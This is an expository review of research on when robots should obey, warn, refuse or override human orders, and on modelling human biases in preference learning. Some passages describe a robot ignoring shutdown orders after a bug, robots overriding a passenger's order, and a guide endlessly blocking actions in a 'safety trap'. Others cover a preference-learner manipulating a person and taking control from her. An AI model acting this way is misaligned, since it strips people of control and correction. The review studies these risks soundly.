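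Carey describes a robot that passes a test of this kind because of a programming error. Its software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. Whenever the person picks the good action, the robot registers the combined action and predicts her choices perfectly. After the initial period, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every shutdown order from then on.

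A robot that fails the test for missing features keeps obeying orders it can't explain, whereas the arm that Bobu and colleagues built disregards pushes it can't explain. One practical reason for the difference is that a robot can carry out an order it doesn't understand, but a push at one moment doesn't specify what the arm should do for the rest of its path.

### Refusing by rule

A robot can also turn down an order without estimating anyone's preferences. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, programmed a small humanoid robot to check five conditions before accepting an order. It must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. Its social role must oblige it to obey this person, and the task must not violate any norm. A supervisor can give it ordinary tasks, but some must come from an administrator. It may decline anything that could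 harm a person or itself.

In a demonstration, a person told a robot standing at the edge of a surface to walk forward. Its sonar found nothing to step on, so it refused and said why. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person promised to catch it. The robot had a rule that allowed exceptions, so it accepted the promise and walked forward when told to again.

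One new fact was enough to change this robot's decision, but the passenger would have to repeat herself four times to leave her car undecided. A car that worked by such rules would have obeyed her, because an order for speed breaks no rule as long as the driving is safe and legal. It would also have obeyed if she had misspoken, so its passengers would get the wrong kind of trip 20% of the time.

The main difficulty is writing the rules. An article in The Conversation from the same laboratory points out that a ball thrown out of a window may land harmlessly in the yard or make a driver swerve and crash. The robot's rule excuses it from any action that could possibly cause harm. Taken literally, that covers almost every action, so in practice the programmers have to list the specific hazards that count.

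In some of the article's other examples, the robot has to infer what the person wants. A forgetful owner tells a care robot to wash the "dirty clothes", which have just come out of the washing machine. Washing them again would harm nobody and break no norm. To depart from the order, the robot would have to work out that the owner wants clean clothes and already has them. Milli and colleagues formalise this kind of reasoning.

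Briggs and Scheutz's work was a proof of concept. Programmers had partly written the explanations by hand, and there was no trial with users. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued in *Why and how robots should say 'no'* that the wording of a refusal matters too.

### Lessons from guide dogs

Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse an order to step into the road when a car is coming, which they call intelligent disobedience. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that machines need the same ability and describes what it would look like at six levels of autonomy.

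| Level | What the machine does alone | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it follows a fixed program | Only apparent: a factory arm stops because its motor is faulty |
| 1 | Supports what a person is doing | A grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
| 2 | Certain well-defined parts of a task | A robot vacuum refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path |
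| 3 | The whole task, in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's stitching when it detects bleeding |
| 4 | Everything, within constraints | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
| 5 | Everything | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

The levels rank machines by autonomy, which is a poor guide to how far they depart from what a person said. The grammar checker at level 1 reverses a decision its user has already made, while the vacuum at level 2 only declines to act. The grammar checker example also conflicts with Mirsky's description of level 1, where the user decides whether to accept a correction. The examples at levels 4 and 5 are speculative, since Mirsky considers the deliberation they require beyond current technology.

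Mirsky also distinguishes intelligent disobedience from rejecting a single command. A guide robot might recognise that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing its user can't manage. It should propose another route now, while she can still reach her destination. To do so, it has to infer where she is going and how she plans to get there. If her plan is unsafe, it can suggest an alternative, ask what she meant or, if necessary, override her.

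Mirsky recommends starting with machines whose goals fully match those of the people they work with, setting clear limits on what they may do, and leaving ultimate control with human designers. One risk is that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey by tricking it into overriding its own safeguards.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a game. The handler proposes an action, and the guide either allows it or blocks it. If the guide blocks it, nothing happens. The handler can tell which actions lead straight to the goal, but only the guide can tell which of the others are harmful. The guide earns 1 for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one or allowing a harmful one.

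The guide doesn't need a reward for reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky argue that if a safe route exists and both sides play optimally, the pair will reach the goal. If there is no safe route, the pair are in what the paper calls a safety trap, where the guide can keep preventing harm indefinitely and the handler never reaches the goal. The guide would score higher in such a trap, because it earns another point each time it blocks something harmful. The analysis assumes that the guide always recognises harm correctly and that the surroundings don't change, neither of which holds at a real road crossing.

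### Asking, warning, refusing and overriding

These proposals involve four different responses to an order:

- Asking: the robot waits for the person to confirm what she wants.
- Warning: it states its concern, then does as she said unless she changes her mind.
- Refusing: it doesn't carry out the order and does nothing in its place.
- Overriding: it does something else instead.

Briggs and Scheutz's robot and the guide in Hornig and Mirsky's game refuse orders, while the robot in the obedience paper overrides them. That robot cannot ask or warn, and it can refuse only if doing nothing is one of its available actions. The paper's theorems support overriding only for a robot with a correct model of the person, and they do not compare overriding with asking.

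To make that comparison in the passenger example, suppose that driving in the wrong style loses 1 point, failing to respond to an emergency loses 100, and asking loses 0.1 because it is a nuisance. Suppose also that the passenger answers reliably. The table gives the average loss on the sixth trip for a car that doesn't consider emergencies and for one that assumes she has an emergency on 1% of trips.

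| Response to the order for speed | No emergencies in the model | Emergencies on 1% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Override | 0.004 | 3.9 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first car should override her without asking. The other car calculates about a 4% chance that she has an emergency, which is enough to make asking the best choice and overriding the worst. A designer who can't list every good reason a passenger might have to hurry has grounds to make the car ask, even when the car's calculation favours overriding.

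Asking the passenger to confirm an order can help even if nobody has told the car about emergencies, because people rarely confirm a slip of the tongue. Suppose she would confirm a mistaken order once in a thousand times and a correct one 999 times in a thousand. A single confirmation would turn odds of 256 to 1 for comfort into about 4 to 1 for speed. The car would then hurry, though it would still misunderstand why she wanted it to.

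A warning gives similar protection if the person who gave the order has time to withdraw it before it does harm. It is less useful to a guide dog's handler who is about to step in front of a car. Refusal suits that case because standing still is safe and the dog needs to know only that the ordered step is dangerous. To override an order, a robot also has to identify a better action. Refusal would not help the ill passenger, because the car would stay parked.

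Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience. Such a robot still needs a way to handle orders it objects to, including what to do if the person insists.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should give reasons whenever it refuses, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals:

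| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has something more important to do, or another machine will do it | In an emergency |

The user has to show that she has the authority to overrule the machine and accept liability for what follows. The table is based on the idea that bystanders, unlike the user, can't consent to a risk on their own behalf. However, the paper contradicts itself about danger to the user. It says a person should have no choice when a guide dog refuses to cross, but the table lets her insist. The table also appears to let a user insist on sending phishing emails, the paper's example of an immoral task, if she accepts the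 liability.

One of the paper's examples resembles the case of the ill passenger. A passenger who needs a hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, the taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to comply. The passenger couldn't do this in the supervision model, where the robot always has the final say. But Slavkovik and colleagues also want users to contest legal and ethical refusals through a structured dialogue with the machine, and someone who urgently needs a hospital may not be able to complete one.

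## Models of how people go wrong

The car that overrode its ill passenger treated her order as a random slip. Unlike random slips, which cancel out over time, errors with a lasting cause add up. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. If her robot made the car's assumptions, even odds at the start and a 20% error rate, then after ten days it would put the odds that she prefers smoking at over a million to one. A model of random error could predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values.

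A modest fix is to let the noise level vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so a robot can expect more mistakes in some situations than in others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with systems trained on people's ratings, argues that this is too coarse. If a situation tends to bias people, a high noise level for that situation also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias. The paper proposes adjusting the level for each answer instead.

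Raising the noise level alone only delays the robot's conclusion about the smoker. The robot needs a model of why she smokes to reach a different conclusion.

### Impatience

Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience from psychology and economics. A person values a future reward at

value / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how impatient she is. With k = 1 and delays in days, a reward of 10 now is worth 10 and a reward of 15 tomorrow is worth 7.5, so she takes the 10. Seen five days ahead, the same rewards are worth 10/6 = 1.67 and 15/7 = 2.14, so she plans to wait for the 15. When the day comes, she changes her mind. The discount factor γ in an ordinary planning model can't produce this reversal, because each extra day of waiting shrinks both rewards by the same fraction.

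Suppose a person likes both donuts and meals at a vegetarian cafe. A robot knows that she values one at 15 and the other at 10, but not which is which. Twice she chooses a donut today over the meal tomorrow. Then she chooses the meal in six days over a donut in five. The table shows the probability the robot assigns to her preferring the meal, starting from 50% and with a noise level of 1.

| Her latest choice | Robot assumes she is patient | Robot assumes hyperbolic discounting |
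|---|---|---|
| Donut today | 0.7% | 48% |
| Donut today, again | under 0.01% | 46% |
| Meal, five days ahead | 0.7% | 67% |

The robot that allows for impatience learns very little from her taking the donuts, since she would probably have taken them either way. It learns more from the choice she made in advance, which the other robot treats as a slip.

Evans and colleagues tested the idea on drawings of a walker looking for lunch. They distinguish two kinds of impatient people. A naive planner doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, so she takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in there instead. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. In one set of three trips, the walker went to the donut shop twice and reached the cafe once, by the longer route. From these trips, their program calculated a 59% probability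 that the walker preferred the cafe. Without the model of impatience, it inferred that the walker preferred donuts and could account for the cafe trip only as noise.

Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought that the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. Another experiment gave firmer support. Its 120 participants, who had already seen the walker go straight to the cafe twice, rated temptation the best explanation both for the trip that ended in the donut shop and for the long way round. Because the walker is imaginary, these experiments can only compare the program with people's guesses, not with real preferences. Evans and colleagues want later work to find a better standard.

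### False beliefs

A person acts on what she believes, so the robot should rate her options as she would:

value of an action to her = sum over possible situations of (her probability for the situation × value of the action in it)

Suppose a woman values noodles at 10 and a salad at 6, and thinks the noodle shop is 90% likely to be open. Walking there has an expected value of 9 to her, so she goes, but the robot knows the shop is closed. If it assumes she knows this too, it can't conclude that she is walking there because she wants noodles.

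This gives the long way round to the cafe a second possible explanation. The route also leads to the noodle shop, so the walker may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the trip without telling them what the walker knew. People cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than avoiding temptation, and the program's three most probable kinds of explanation were also the three that people gave most often. The robot therefore has to consider both a preference for the cafe and a preference for noodles until it finds out what the walker knew.

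People can also be wrong about how a machine responds to its controls. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's beliefs about the controls from her actions. They record her doing tasks whose goals they know, then use a program to find the version of the machine's physics under which a noisily rational person would be most likely to press the same buttons. The program needs several tasks, because her actions in a single task could be explained by a belief that every button leads straight to the target.

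A robot with this estimate can work out where she meant to go with each command and choose the command that actually leads there. It can also use the estimate in IRL. Reddy and colleagues simulated a user who had mixed up the four direction buttons on a grid. Standard IRL failed to learn this user's reward function, but succeeded once it had the estimated beliefs. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and the reward function together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

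They then asked twelve people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players acted as though gravity were weaker than it was, and a slowed-down version of the game's physics best explained their play. When the program translated their commands, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also felt that they understood the physics better (6.00 against 4.58), although the program had changed only their commands.

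The fitted physics may not be what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues note that someone who knows the rules perfectly may still plan with a simpler version, because planning with the real rules takes too much thought. That doesn't matter much for helping her land. A bigger limitation is that the method starts from tasks with known goals. Without them, learning the right beliefs was usually too difficult.

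### Limited planning, attention and memory

A person may know the rules and still not think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model someone who plans a little, acts, and plans again. Each time, she considers a limited number of positions, which the model draws at random. She tends to look first at positions that seem to lie on a short route:

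P(position considered next) ∝ exp(−estimated length of the route through it / search noise)

When her budget runs out, she heads for the most promising position she has found.

The main example is a maze with three gems, in which each key opens one door. A player who wants the blue gem needs two keys. She takes one, walks on, then turns back for the other. Human observers infer from the turn that she wants the blue gem, and so does the planning model. A noisily rational model still rates the yellow gem as the most likely goal, because it treats the turn as a few random missteps. In another game, the player uses up her key on the first door to the blue gem, so she can never reach it. The planning model still infers that she wanted it.

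Eight people judged the player's goal in ten such games, six of which contained mistakes. The planning model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the noisily rational model. This was a small pilot, and the people could have been wrong about the player's goal.

After a quarter of the moves in the maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, against 44% for a noisily rational version of IRL. After three quarters of the moves, the program was still at 74% and IRL had reached 80%. IRL had an advantage because it was given the moves in advance. The program had one too, because its own planning model had generated the games with mistakes. When five real people played, the program picked the right gem 79% of the time. It took about 3 seconds to start, against 150 for IRL, because IRL has to solve the maze for every gem beforehand.

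More recent work models other limits on thought. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer from someone's actions which objects she tends to notice. A driver who passes close to an obstacle may not have seen it, but standard IRL would infer that she doesn't mind being near it. They applied the method to traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, but the drivers whose attention they estimated were trained programs. *More Than Irrational* (2025) traces biased beliefs to limited memory, which earlier models had mostly left out.

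### Similar options counted separately

Some of the noisily rational model's errors arise because it counts similar options separately. Suppose two equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The formula gives each a probability of 50%. Add two more paths on the right that are almost identical to the original one there, and the probability of going left falls to 25%, although the person's real decision has hardly changed. This problem arises constantly in robotics, because an arm can make the same movement in endless slightly different ways.

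Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for it by dividing each path's weight by how much it resembles the others:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward / β) / (total similarity to all available paths)

If the three paths on the right count as identical, each gets a third of the weight, and the left path stays at 50%.

An online experiment tested the correction with 77 people. Among participants shown one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Among those shown one on the left and three on the right, 41% went left. Based on the first group's result, the noisily rational formula predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and the corrected formula predicts 47.5%. Only the 23% prediction differed significantly from the observed 41%. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither formula predicted.

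The same miscounting affects what a robot learns. The robot learns too little from a demonstrated path with many close alternatives and too much from one with few. In the first case, the uncorrected formula makes the person's choice look improbable under any reward function. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. They had no way to check which of the robot's conclusions were right, but they measured how much the conclusions depended on which alternative paths the robot happened to consider. With one demonstration and up to 100 alternatives, the correction made the conclusions more consistent when the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop. It made them less consistent when the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations and the robot considered few alternatives.

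### Habits

Models of noisy rationality assume that a person's mistakes are independent of each other, but real people tend to repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who has three routes to work and takes the slower route A four days in a row. If a robot already knows that she wants to get there quickly and treats her errors as independent, those four days don't change its forecast for the fifth.

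Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead:

P(policy) ∝ exp(expected total reward of the policy / β)

The person settles on a way of behaving, usually a fairly good one, and the robot infers which one from her actions. Suppose that 70% of people settle on route B, the fastest, 20% on route A and 10% on route C. Each day, everyone has a 90% chance of taking their usual route and a 5% chance of taking each of the others. At first, the robot predicts a 22% chance that she will take A. After she takes A once, its forecast for the next day rises to 75%, and after four days on A it reaches 90%.

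There are far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn a set of random numbers into a policy, favouring policies that earn high rewards and differ from one another. The training used the reward function and no recordings of people. They tested their model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game about cooking and delivering soup. In all three kitchens, the noisily rational model was no better than chance at predicting a player's next action. Laidlaw and Dragan's model did nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of people playing, and it adapted to a new player within a single game of under three minutes.

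They also trained robot partners with each model. Partners trained with a model of human habits did better than those trained with a model of random noise, though the test used a program that imitated people in place of a human. Partners with a memory of the player's earlier moves did little better than those without, so most of the gain did not come from adapting to the individual.

All this assumes that the robot knows the reward function. If it doesn't, four days on route A might mean that she likes the view. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward learning too, but leave that to future work.

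People also change their behaviour as they find out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), a person chooses noisily according to her current estimates of what each option is worth to her. The total error in those estimates over her first T choices must grow more slowly than T. If the total is at most √T, for example, the average error is at most 0.1 over the first 100 choices and 0.01 over the first 10,000. A robot watching her therefore has reason to give her later choices more weight.

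### When a bias reveals more

One might expect a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can reveal more, provided the robot knows the bias. They took the usual calculation of an action's expected total reward and changed one part of it at a time. Five of their changes are:

| Bias | Change to the calculation | Example |
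|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale | With n = 2, odds of 80:20 become 94:6 |
| Optimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale | With ω = 1, an even chance of 1 or 0 becomes a 73% chance of 1 |
| Loss aversion | Count a gain of r as log(1 + r) and a loss of r as −c × log(1 + r) | With c = 2, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a loss of 10 as −4.8 |
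| Short-sightedness | Ignore rewards more than h steps away | With h = 3, a reward four steps away counts for nothing |
| Attention to peaks | Count the best moment instead of the total | Rewards of 0, 0 and 9 beat 3, 3 and 4 |

In one driving example, a driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot about speed and merges if she cares less, so only her behaviour shows what she wants. In simulations with four possible reward functions, the robot gave the true one an average probability of about 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44% at five steps and 25% at seven. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores.) Guessing among four gives 25%, so the robot had learned almost nothing at seven steps.

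Random error can help for a similar reason. Someone who never errs takes coffee every morning whether it is worth 2 more than tea to her or only 0.2 more. Someone who errs with a noise level of 1 takes it on 88% of mornings in the first case and 55% in the second, so over time the robot can tell how much she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems the robot can learn the reward function exactly from a noisy person's complete pattern of choices but can learn nothing about it from a rational person's.

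In small, randomly generated problems, every bias tested except loss aversion made the person more informative at some strength. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made her less informative.

The benefit can disappear if the robot has the wrong model. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she hasn't considered a larger one farther off. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the two are worth about the same to her. In the simulations, mistakes like this could leave the robot worse off than if it had ignored her behaviour. A robot that knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength, or that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, still did better in many cases than one that assumed noisy rationality.

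All the people in these tests were simulated, because Chan and colleagues could not assign biases to real participants or check their true reward functions. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but nobody had tried this with real users. They also gave the robot its model of the bias, so the tests do not show whether a robot could learn such a model from behaviour alone.

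## Whether mistakes can be told apart from preferences

Chan and colleagues told their robot which bias the driver had, but a robot in someone's home would have to infer that person's biases and preferences together from the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a robot cannot separate the two, however much behaviour it observes, unless its designers add assumptions about people.

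### Three explanations of the same habits

A person has a reward function, R, which says what she wants. She also has some way of turning wants into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner, p. The planner includes all her skill, haste and bias. Her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, results from the two together:

p(R) = π

The robot sees only her behaviour. To give it the best possible chance, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that it already knows π completely, so it can predict everything she will do. It still has to find p and R, and many pairs produce the same π.

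Suppose a woman takes coffee instead of tea every morning and smokes a cigarette every day after lunch.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational chooser | Coffee 1, tea 0; cigarette 1, no cigarette 0 | Takes the option with the highest value | Keep her supplied with coffee and cigarettes |
| Perverse chooser | Coffee −1, tea 0; cigarette −1, no cigarette 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Make her tea and hide the cigarettes |
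| Creature of habit | Nothing: every option is worth 0 | Coffee at breakfast and a cigarette after lunch, whatever their value | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

All three explanations predict every cup and every cigarette, and the same three kinds of explanation can be constructed for any behaviour. The rational chooser's reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The perverse chooser has the negative of that reward function and picks whatever scores lowest. The creature of habit has the behaviour written directly into her planner and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Because her planner ignores rewards, any other reward function would fit her behaviour equally well, so every reward function is compatible with every behaviour.

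Her friends might say that she likes coffee and would rather not smoke, but gives in to a craving after lunch. That explanation predicts the same actions as the other three, so the robot can't confirm it by watching her.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in IRL. A robot can't tell a person's values from the same values doubled, but this is harmless because both lead to the same choices. If the robot has only seen her choose between coffee and tea, it can find out whether she likes juice by offering her some. New situations don't help it tell her mistakes from her preferences, because here it already knows what she would do in every situation.

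Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible. If the worst possible robot could lose a person 100 points, no robot can rule out losing that person 50. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot settle what ought to be.

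### Why the simplest explanation need not be right

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. A standard method halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit of program length, so an explanation 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

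Any program that contains her planner and her reward function can also produce her behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour, and the explanations in the table are hardly any longer. The habit planner consists of that description and an instruction to ignore values. The rational chooser consists of the description, a line that gives a value of 1 to whatever action the description specifies, and an instruction to pick the action with the highest value, and the perverse chooser adds two minus signs to these.

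Her friends' explanation must also record that the coffee reflects her wishes and the cigarette doesn't, and how strong the craving is. For a real person the list would be very long, because it would need details like these for every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that one person may change her mind about it, so behaviour alone can't supply the missing details.

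They could not prove that the sensible explanation is longer, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. Reversed signs are harder to deal with. In any ordinary language, reversing both what she wants and how she chooses adds almost nothing to the program's length. So even if favoring simplicity led the robot to the right explanation, it would give the robot hardly any reason to prefer that explanation to its opposite. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

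### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann still allow that people can know what someone wants. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest finding a minimal set to give to machines.

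An obvious assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the perverse chooser, but on its own it favours the rational chooser, who never errs, which would mean the woman wants her cigarettes. Designers also have to limit what she could want, for example by assuming that she wants the same things at noon as at night. If she throws the packet away every night and buys another at noon, one of these actions must then be a mistake, but the assumption doesn't show which. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead assumes that people's errors shrink with experience, which would not help with a smoker who never improves.

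She could also tell the robot that she wishes she didn't smoke. But speech is behaviour too, and she might say this out of habit without meaning it, or to please her doctor while being content to smoke. The robot has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own assessments can settle the matter, because the order of survey questions can affect how people describe their values, and people tend to overlook their own biases. Even so, designers would find it much easier to assume that people are usually sincere than to list every bias.

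Another option is to observe a person in situations where she can be expected to choose well. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been playing confidently. She stays in. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he will. These explanations give her opposite reward functions. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards would show which explanation is right, provided one assumes that she chooses well once she knows the facts.

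If Alice were a computer program, one could also read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variables represent what their names suggest. If Alice were human, someone would first have to work out what the corresponding parts of her brain represent.

This ambiguity is worse when the robot can influence people. If a manipulative advertisement leads someone to buy a product, perhaps she now wants it, or perhaps the advertisement bypassed her judgement. Suppose a robot could leave her alone, with an outcome worth 10 to her, or steer her towards something worth 100 if her new wish is genuine and 9.5 by her original wishes. Even if the robot thinks the new wish has only a 1% chance of being genuine, it values steering her at 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, more than the 10 she would get otherwise, so it steers her. Armstrong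 and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument by Milli and colleagues that a robot should not always obey. If someone makes mistakes, a robot that serves her preferences as well as possible has a reason to take control away from her.

### Learning biases from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a neural network can learn how people plan if its designers add only a few assumptions. It illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong bias with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a robot that blamed impatience for the delay might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

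The simulated demonstrators moved through small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds: an ideal planner, two impatient ones, a short-sighted one, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where each move would take them. Each kind came with and without random errors, making twelve in all.

Shah and colleagues assumed that each demonstrator plans the same way in every maze. That isn't enough to tell mistakes from preferences, because a demonstrator who consistently seeks the worst outcome also plans the same way everywhere. They therefore tested two further assumptions separately. In one test, they gave the robot the true rewards for 7,000 mazes, and it used them to learn how the demonstrator plans before inferring the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, they withheld all the true rewards, and the robot assumed that the demonstrator was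 close to ideal. Its network first learned to imitate ideal planners, then adjusted its planner and its estimates of the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The table shows how much of the possible reward a robot would collect by planning with the rewards it had inferred, averaged over the twelve demonstrators.

| What the robot assumed | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator never errs | 67.0% |
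| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Known rewards in some mazes | 89.5% |
| The demonstrator is close to ideal | 86.4% |
| Only that the demonstrator plans in the same way everywhere | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result in practice. Without the near-ideal starting point, the network predicted an ideal demonstrator's moves in altered mazes more accurately (72% correct, against 64%), but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

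Learning the planner also lost some accuracy, because the network could only approximate planning. When the demonstrator was ideal, a program that planned exactly collected 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learning methods collected 86.9% and 88.5%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results are more favorable to learning than that. The exact program did better with all six demonstrators that made no random errors. When the otherwise ideal demonstrator made random errors, however, the exact program collected only 8.7%, while the robot that knew some of the rewards collected 91.4%.

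All of this happened in simulation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people may have different biases in different tasks. A household also could not show its robot 7,000 tasks with known rewards.

### Testing people instead of watching them

A robot could also intervene and see how someone reacts. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study when this works for a person who is learning from experience which option is best. Imagine a diner who recognises every good meal but mistakes 40% of bad meals for good ones. If half of a restaurant's meals are good, 70% will seem good to her (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). An unbiased diner whose restaurant really serves good meals 70% of the time has the same experience. Biechy and colleagues prove that if both diners start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, any given sequence of choices is as likely from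 one as from the other. An observer who sees only where they eat can only guess which one is biased. To do better, the observer would need to know how good the food really was.

They also prove that a person with confirmation bias, who is less likely to notice bad results when she expects good ones, may stay with a worse option forever. A test can help reveal this bias. Suppose a diner has had 18 good meals at a restaurant and no bad ones, so she expects a good meal with 95% probability. If she is biased, her chance of noticing a bad meal is the square of the probability she gives to having one, initially 1 in 400. The robot arranges 40 bad meals in a row. An unbiased diner's expectation of a good meal falls to 32%. The biased diner has about a 97% chance of noticing none of the bad meals, in which case her expectation rises to 98%.

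The test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on what she expects. For example, if she misses some good meals but recognises every bad one, 40 bad meals have the same effect on her as on anyone else. The robot must also be able to control what happens to her. It must know in advance what form her bias might take, so the test still rests on an assumption about people. Nobody has yet settled whether a robot could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

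### How much a slightly wrong model costs

Any model of people that a designer supplies will be at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function.

In the worst case, a robot with an almost perfect model of a person can still be badly wrong about what she wants. Suppose a robot sees someone turn a dial that runs from 0 to 1 all the way to 1, and infers that she wants a high setting. She may want a low one but have an odd attraction to settings very close to 1. If that range is narrow enough, she will hardly ever choose a setting in it, so the robot's model of her is almost perfect. But this time she did, and the robot's conclusion is wrong by nearly the full range of the dial. Hong and colleagues prove that a person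 like this is possible for any model and any set of observations, as long as actions vary continuously. Their proof has her depart from the model in exactly the actions the robot observed, which they consider unlikely in practice.

Under more favourable conditions they prove a limit:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error of the model

The model's error measures how far its probabilities are from the person's own in the situations she actually meets. The constant c is larger when her behaviour changes more sharply with what she wants. Halving the model's error halves the limit. The main condition is roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it never becomes attractive again as that reward rises further. For instance, making chocolate better should never lead someone who already prefers chocolate to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues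 give a simple maze where the condition fails, because going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The limit can be too loose to be useful. If a person misjudges where her actions lead, their formula caps the model's error at

2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)²

times the size of her misjudgement. Their own maze tests had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, which gives a multiplier of 75,000.

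The tests went much better than that. With simulated biases, the error in the inferred reward grew only gradually as the model got worse. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The robot then inferred the landing pad's location from the program's play, and it was more accurate when its model was closer to the program. But in each test the robot had to infer only one number. The analysis also assumes that a single reward function fits best, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

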